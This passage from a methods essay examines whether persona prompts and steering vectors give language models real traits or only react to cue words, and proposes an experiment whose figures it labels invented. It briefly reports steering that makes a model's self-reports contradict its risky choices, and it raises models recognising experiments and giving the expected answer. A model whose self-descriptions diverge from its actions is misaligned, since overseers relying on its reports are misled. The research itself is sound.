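Here the qᵢ are the surface directions, rescaled to length 1 and made perpendicular to one another so that nothing gets subtracted twice. The dot product v · qᵢ is the amount of v along qᵢ.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the surface direction "choose a large quantity" was q = (1, 0). For a steering vector v = (0.3, 0.95), v · q = 0.3, so removing the part of v along q gives v′ = (0.3, 0.95) − 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.95), which is only about 5% shorter than v. But if the model's choice depended four times as much on the first number as on the second, the effect would fall from 4 × 0.3 + 0.95 = 2.15 to 0.95, a loss of 56%. Similarly, in one analysis of the actual task-instruction vectors, removing 5% of their length in this way reduced their effect on the games by 59%.

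With all twelve directions removed, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games (95% interval 18% to 47%), and the own-choice vectors kept 74% (69% to 80%). The 32% depends on the averaging method, and dividing the average effect after removal by the average effect before it gives 14%. The remaining task-instruction effect on the games did not exceed the control at any strength tested. The task-instruction vectors kept more of their effect on self-reports, about 65%.

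Quantity seems to have been the main cue. The direction built from "Always turn over many cards" by itself changed choices in the card game more than the explicit command to take risks did (2.9 against 1.9 in log odds). Removing only the directions for many cards and many pumps reduced the effect of the task-instruction vectors to 43% of its original size, while removing the direction for card-game vocabulary did not reduce it.

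Removing the card and pump directions may have taken out part of a real preference for risk, because taking a risk in this game means turning over many cards. This objection is less convincing for the directions built from numerals, which have no connection with risk. Removing those still reduced the effect of the task-instruction vectors by about 42%.

### Vectors made from the model's own choices

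The own-choice vectors can't contain persona wording because the researchers used none to build them. They ranked rounds of a game by how many cards or pumps the model would choose, then contrasted its activations in the high and low rounds. These vectors had the largest effects on the model's choices in the games and lost the least when the researchers removed the surface directions.

The own-choice vectors did not represent a general taste for risk. When applied to the other game, an own-choice vector had only 7% of the effect of a vector built for that game (95% interval 3% to 13%). The model may have chosen more cards when a round offered better odds. If so, the vector from the card game might represent good odds in a round rather than a liking for risk, and a signal about card rounds would have little meaning in a game with balloons.

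Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found more transfer in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles, then used its activations to predict which gambles it preferred and turned the result into a steering vector. Steering worked on new gambles, ratings of how risky 150 real activities are, and what the model wrote about those activities. A vector built from word lists that included "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the gambles. This supports Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that vectors built from a model's own choices steer behaviour better than vectors built from descriptions.

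The evidence for a single risk preference is weaker. Zhu and colleagues picked the layer that gave the largest effect on each task, layer 39 for the gambles and layer 8 for the ratings. Each layer has its own vector, so the two results came from different vectors. The ratings and the writing also measure the model's statements about risk rather than the risks it takes.

### Steering reports and choices in opposite directions

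If one internal disposition controlled both self-reports and choices, the vectors for each should point in similar directions. Kocielnik and colleagues found the two sets of vectors nearly unrelated. Removing the self-report directions from the vectors that moved choices left 92% to 97% of their effect intact. Removing the own-choice directions from the task-instruction vectors likewise left all of their effect on self-reports intact.

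The researchers then combined one vector of each kind. When both vectors pushed towards risk or both towards caution, self-reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. An experimenter can therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks. A questionnaire used as a manipulation check would then indicate the opposite of the model's behaviour.

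### New questions are not new tasks

Researchers commonly build persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits) from one set of questions and test them on another. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions to build vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and 20 different, neutral questions to test them. A second model discarded any answer used to build the vectors that was incoherent or failed to show the trait. The researchers also tested random and shuffled vectors.

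Testing a vector on new questions prevents it from succeeding just because it carries the content of particular answers. For example, if an evil persona had advised keeping the cash from a lost wallet, the vector could score well on the same question by reproducing that answer. However, a judge model still scores how strongly the text expresses the trait, so new questions of this kind are not held-out tasks in the sense used here. Steering does well on such measures. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but these scores give little evidence of how steering affects choices in a game.

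The choice of questions matters too. Kocielnik and colleagues used twelve questions written for the Big Five for one of their risk vectors, including one about handling a looming deadline. The risk-seeking answers described a lack of planning, which suggests low conscientiousness. Yet the vector raised self-reported conscientiousness along with the other four traits, so reading the source texts is not enough to tell what a vector will do.

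Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's initial training, and vectors from this stage still steered the finished model. The vectors therefore don't depend on the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This result fits both the trait view and the stereotype view, since a model could learn traits or stereotypes from ordinary text.

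### How far the risk results apply

Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking, which may be unusually hard to find. They note that people's answers to different risk questionnaires agree fairly well, but their behaviour in risk games correlates only weakly with those answers and with their behaviour in other risk games. A model that imitated people well might show the same pattern. Cooperation could be different, since the generosity vector carried over to several games. But none of the cooperation studies removed surface directions, so we don't know how much of their effects would remain if those directions were removed.

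The method may also have missed dispositions that a single direction can't capture. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations for one concept can form several clusters. Choosing a direction for each input improved scores on a truthfulness test by an average of 9.9% over the best method that used the same direction for every input.

The researchers also measured activations at different points for different vectors. For task instructions and the model's own choices, they measured just before the model chose a number. For most descriptions of a person, they measured while the model read unrelated text, which may have made those vectors less suited to changing a decision. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that the task-instruction vectors lost most of their effect without the surface directions, even though they came from the decision point. The descriptions also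 affected self-reports more than choices when given as prompts, which don't depend on where activations are measured.

The researchers acknowledge that their list of surface directions is incomplete. A cue they missed would make the remaining effect look too large, so wording may account for even more of the task instructions' effect than the 32% suggests. The balloon results are less reliable than the card results, because the models gave only about 4% of their probability to valid answers in the balloon game.

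All four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose activations outside researchers can't change. Each game also produced a single number, whereas a refund agent makes a series of decisions and sees the results of earlier ones. A small push towards generosity could therefore build up over a conversation, or disappear once a customer starts to take advantage of it.

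## An experimental design that separates trait from cue

An experimenter can combine the tests that need only prompts, which also work on the leading commercial models. The experiment described here uses the earlier example of the model that cooperates more after reading "You are warm and cooperative", and estimates how much of the increase depends on the word "cooperative". All of its results are invented.

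### Five kinds of prompt

The experimenter starts with a plain paragraph of about 100 words on someone's job, town and daily routine, and changes one part of it.

| Condition | Example of the part that changes |
|---|---|
| Neutral persona | "You take the bus to work and usually eat lunch at your desk." |
| Trait adjectives | "You are warm and cooperative." |
| Cue-free description | "You remember birthdays, and when a friend is late you assume there was a good reason." |
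| Indirect induction | "In March you drove a neighbour to hospital. In May your brother broke your camera, and you told him not to replace it." |
| Bare command | "Cooperate." |

The persona paragraph has the same length in every condition, so the neutral persona controls for length and for having a persona at all. The indirect induction lists past acts without commenting on them, and the acts come from family and neighbourhood life because the tasks are about work. Fine-tuning on stories would hide the trait better, but the experimenter would also have to train a second copy of the model on neutral stories.

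The bare command shows the effect of the word "cooperate" without any description of a warm person. It also shows whether a prompt can change the choice at all. If the adjectives change choices only where the command does, there is little reason to think they induced a trait.

Each condition has 20 wordings.

### Three kinds of task

The near task is a prisoner's dilemma disguised as office work. Two branches of a company each choose a delivery plan, and the prompt lists how many thousand dollars each combination saves each branch (5, 3, 1 or 0). The plans are called "Cooperate" and "Go alone". The disguise must leave the game itself unchanged. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines this condition as

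u′(new name of a, new name of b) = u(a, b)

for every pair of moves a and b, where u and u′ are a player's payoffs in the original and the disguised game.

In the held-out task, the model divides credit for a report that it wrote with a colleague. No option contains "cooperate" or a synonym. The colleague's contribution is the same in every run because, if another copy of the model played the colleague, the persona could change the situations the model faced as well as its response to them. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran into this problem in a bargaining game in which one model played both sides, and solved it by presenting a fixed schedule of offers.

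The unrelated choice is between two equally suitable file formats for the report. A choice between an orange and a grey phone case would be a poor control, because "warm" also describes colours.

All the tasks look like routine work, and each run is a separate conversation without a questionnaire. The experimenter should also randomise the order of the options. In one of the twelve models that Bin Tareaf tested, listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points.

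### The conflict test

In the near task, the word "cooperate" and the generous payoffs belong to the same plan, so a model that responds to either one makes the same choice. The conflict test swaps the plans' names, so "Cooperate" now has the selfish payoffs and "Go alone" has the generous ones. A warm trait should move the model towards "Go alone", while a response to the word should move it towards "Cooperate".

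Ong (2026) tried such a swap without personas in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both older models, played the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma 20 times per version. When the prompt named the game, the models always chose "cooperate", even after the payoffs were swapped. When the prompt described an unnamed competition with moves X and Y, swapping the payoffs raised the share of Y choices from 0–25% to 70–100%.

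Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, combined a label swap with personas in GPT-4.1. Without a persona, the model chose the option called "Defect" in all 40 decisions, although the other option had a higher payoff whatever the opponent did. It switched when Nakajima added any of 16 personas, half of them competitive. The switch is ambiguous because the option it moved to was called "Cooperate" and also had the higher payoff. Nakajima also did not test neutral text of the same length, so the presence of any extra text might explain the switch.

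These results show why the conflict test also needs the neutral persona. Choosing "Cooperate" in the swapped game could reflect the word or self-interest, so the experimenter should measure how far the warm persona's choices shift from the neutral persona's. Bin Tareaf classifies a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit the altered payoffs, as following the familiar script if at most 30% do, and as mixed otherwise. These cut-offs are useful for describing a model but don't isolate a persona's effect, since a model that scores 72% with a persona may also score 72% without one.

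Suppose the adjectives raise generous choices by 28 points with the ordinary names and lower them by 10 points, from 46% to 36%, with the swapped names. If the effects of payoffs and names simply add, then

payoff effect + name effect = 28

payoff effect − name effect = −10

The payoff effect is therefore 9 points and the name effect 19.

A model may also misread the swapped game. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step in one of Ong's versions, it got part of the altered payoffs wrong, writing that a defector still goes free. A kind model that made this mistake would choose the selfish plan by accident. The experimenter should ask the model, in separate conversations, which plan saves the other branch more money, and treat the conflict test as uninformative if the model often answers incorrectly.

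### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the warm personas with the neutral one.

| Explanation | Cue-free and indirect texts, near task | Held-out task | Unrelated choice | Adjectives, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | More cooperation | More credit for the colleague | No change | More choices of the generous plan |
| Obeyed instruction | Little change | No more change than with the bare command | No change | More choices of the plan called "Cooperate" |
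| Performed stereotype | More cooperation | More credit, perhaps far more than warm people give | May change | More choices of the generous plan |
| Recognition of the experiment | More cooperation if the purpose is still obvious | More credit if the purpose is obvious | No change | Depends on which result the model thinks the experimenter wants |

The conflict test does not separate a trait from a stereotype, since a model playing a kind character would also choose the generous plan. Separating them requires the unrelated choice and a comparison with people. To study recognition, the experimenter can repeat part of the near task with an announcement that it is a psychology experiment. If the persona's effect is much larger with the announcement, recognition can change the result.

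### Splitting the 28 points

Suppose the experiment gives these results, in per cent of runs.

| Condition | Chose "Cooperate" | Gave the colleague at least half the credit | Chose the first file format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 54 | 50 | 48 |
| Trait adjectives | 82 | 61 | 49 |
| Cue-free description | 63 | 60 | 47 |
| Indirect induction | 62 | 59 | 48 |
| Bare command | 96 | 52 | 49 |

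The adjectives raise cooperation by 28 points, from 54 to 82. Removing the cues lowers it to 63, which eliminates 19 of those points and leaves 9.

The held-out task supports this split. The adjectives and the cue-free description have almost the same effect on it (11 and 10 points), and the command has hardly any. So the word "cooperative" seems to increase the effect only when an option contains the same word, while the rest of the effect extends to sharing credit.

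The 9-point difference might still come from which descriptions the experimenter happened to write. To test this, the experimenter calculates one cooperation rate for each of the 20 neutral and 20 cue-free texts, then repeatedly shuffles the 40 rates between the two conditions. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference of at least 9 points in either direction, ordinary variation among wordings is an unlikely explanation.

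If wordings of the same kind differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and each gets 50 runs, the variance formula given earlier puts the standard error of the 9-point difference at about 3.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. That is enough evidence that a difference remains, but not enough to estimate its size precisely. Using 40 wordings with 25 runs each would narrow the interval to about 3 to 15 points with the same total number of runs.

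Nakajima's study had 96 games per condition, but they came from only 16 personas, which differed greatly from one another. Nakajima estimates that the 96 games provided about as much information as 17 or 18 independent ones. Making the game more likely to continue had an average effect of 8 points, with a conservative interval from −17 to +33.

### What the subtraction assumes

Attributing the 19 points to the cues requires two assumptions. The first is that the effects of cue and trait are additive. The word "cooperative" might raise cooperation more when the rest of the text describes a warm person, in which case part of the 19 points would come from the combination of the two. An extra condition can test this by adding the word to the neutral persona without describing a trait, as in "You buy your groceries at a cooperative supermarket". If the effects are additive, this text should raise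 cooperation from 54% to about 73%. A smaller increase would suggest that the word has its effect mainly as part of a description of a person.

Whether effects add also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the cue-free description produces 9/28 of the effect, or 32%. In log odds, the three rates are 0.16, 0.53 and 1.52, and the cue-free description produces 27% of the effect. These figures are close, but they can differ a lot when rates approach 0% or 100%, so the experimenter should choose the scale beforehand.

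The second assumption is that the cue-free description conveys as much warmth as the adjectives. If it conveys less, some of the 19 points may have disappeared because the trait became weaker. Independent raters who don't know the hypothesis should rate how warm the person in each text is and how sure they are of their own rating. The experimenter could write 40 cue-free descriptions and keep the 20 whose ratings best match those of the adjectives, provided the selection is made before anyone sees how the model responds to them. Human raters are better for this than a language model, which might rely on the same cues as the model in the experiment.

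Even if both assumptions hold, the subtraction and the conflict test measure slightly different things. The subtraction removes everything the cue words contribute, while the conflict test isolates the part that depends on the plan's name. Suppose a model takes "cooperative" to mean "choose what is best for both branches", checks the numbers and picks the generous plan under either name. The subtraction counts this as an effect of the cue, but the conflict test counts it as an effect of the payoffs. Both methods give 19 and 9 on the invented figures, but they may give different results on real data. If the conflict test gave a name effect of only 5 points, the model would mostly be acting on what "cooperative" means.

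### From results to conclusions

The experimenter should write a table like this one before collecting data.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cue-free and indirect texts work about as well as the adjectives, the held-out task changes, the unrelated choice doesn't, and the adjectives favour the generous plan under swapped names | A trait effect in tasks like these |
| Only the adjectives and the command raise cooperation, and under swapped names both favour the plan called "Cooperate" | A response to wording |
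| The cue-free description keeps part of the effect, and the held-out task changes | A mixed effect, with an estimate and interval for each part |
| The cue-free description works in the near task but not in the held-out task, although a direct order changes the held-out task | An effect limited to this kind of game |
| The cue-free description works, but the indirect induction doesn't | An effect of describing a warm person, unless the listed acts were too weak to convey warmth |
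| All warm texts also change the unrelated choice | A broader change, possibly a stereotype, to compare with data from people |
| The effect appears only when the prompt announces an experiment | A demand effect |
| The cue-free description fails, and raters found it less warm than the adjectives | None, because the trait may have been lost with the cues |
| The neutral persona already cooperates in nearly every run, or the command has no effect | None, because the task can't show an increase |
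| Some warm wordings raise cooperation, others lower it, and the average is near zero | No general effect of warm personas, with the spread among wordings reported |

The running example belongs in the third row. About a third of the effect remains without the cues, and a similar effect appears in another task. Saying "the persona made the model more cooperative by 28 points" would therefore be true of this prompt and this game, but would overstate the trait's effect.

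### Where published guidance stops

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) comes closest to addressing this problem. Lin says a manipulation must embody the theoretical cause, "not merely its linguistic correlates". For example, a prompt that begins "Everyone agrees that..." may produce the language of conformity without any social pressure. Lin also warns that asking how "a highly conscientious person" would plan a week mainly measures instruction-following. To separate real effects from artefacts, Lin suggests crossing the manipulation with irrelevant features such as formatting. This would detect a model that reacts to bullet points, but the word "cooperative" is relevant to the trait and also reveals the expected answer, so it needs a separate condition.

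*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers seven tactics based on tests of four models. It advises avoiding personas unless the research requires them, which doesn't help when the persona is the subject of the study. None of the seven tactics deals with cues in the persona text. The paper's data are still useful for choosing tasks. Personas significantly changed 51.8% of the results for players responding to offers in the ultimatum game, but only 12.5% in a game about contributing to a shared fund and none in a test of whether spending choices were consistent. An experimenter who used only the spending test might wrongly conclude that personas have no effect.

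*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) addresses choices that researchers make after seeing results. Vaccaro measured models' anchoring scores in 2,430 reasonable versions of one experiment and found that they ranged from below zero to well above those usual in people. As a remedy, Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting data. For the persona experiment, that means registering every persona text word for word, along with the raters' results, the exact model version and the number of prompts tried during piloting.

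A preregistered test can still be invalid. Nakajima registered a rule that searched 32 combinations of persona and wording for one that responded to incentives, but the rule did not correct for the number of combinations tested. A stricter analysis added later had only six games per combination, too few to produce a p-value below about .075. Running the planned analysis on simulated data would have revealed both problems. In the present design, the experimenter could name three main comparisons (the cue-free description in the near and held-out tasks, and the adjectives under swapped names) and correct for testing all three.

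### Ceilings, refusals and cost

A pilot with only the neutral persona shows whether cooperation has room to rise. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", and in 36% to 52% when they were called "Circle" and "Square". Neutral names would leave room for a rise but remove the cue that the near task needs. A better solution is to prepare several games with increasing rewards for selfishness and register a rule such as "if the neutral persona cooperates in more than 80% of pilot runs, use the next game". The experimenter must also keep constant whether the model reasons before answering, since Llama-3-70B went from full cooperation to almost none when it reasoned first.

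Refusals and unclear answers should count as outcomes. Suppose the neutral persona gives 540 cooperative choices, 360 selfish ones and 100 refusals in 1,000 runs, while the adjectives give 820, 160 and 20. The effect is 28 points if every run is counted. Leaving out refusals changes the cooperation rates to 60.0% and 83.7%, and the effect to 23.7 points. The persona has changed both how often the model answers and what it chooses, so the experimenter should report all three counts. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that 49% to 69% of GPT-4o's replies to a trolley dilemma did not clearly answer the question, so leaving out such replies can change the results a great deal.

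That study also found that the same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to an identical prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. If an experimenter had run the neutral persona on the first date and the warm one on the second, the drift would have looked like an effect of warmth. Running all conditions in random order within each session prevents this.

The model runs are cheap. Five conditions, each with 20 wordings run 50 times, make 5,000 runs per task. The four tasks (the near task, its swapped version, the held-out task and the unrelated choice) need 20,000 runs. The 30,530 calls in Nakajima's records averaged about 430 tokens of input and 1.5 of output. At that length, the experiment's input would total 8.6 million tokens and cost about $26 at an assumed price of $3 per million. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning in each run, the output would add 10 million tokens,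 or $150 at an assumed $15 per million.

The human ratings may cost more. If 20 people each spend half a minute on each of 60 texts (20 with adjectives and 40 cue-free candidates), the work takes 10 hours, or $200 at an assumed $20 an hour. Before collecting the ratings, an experimenter can have a model reason aloud about each text to look for obvious problems. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses simulated participants to find survey questions that people might misread.
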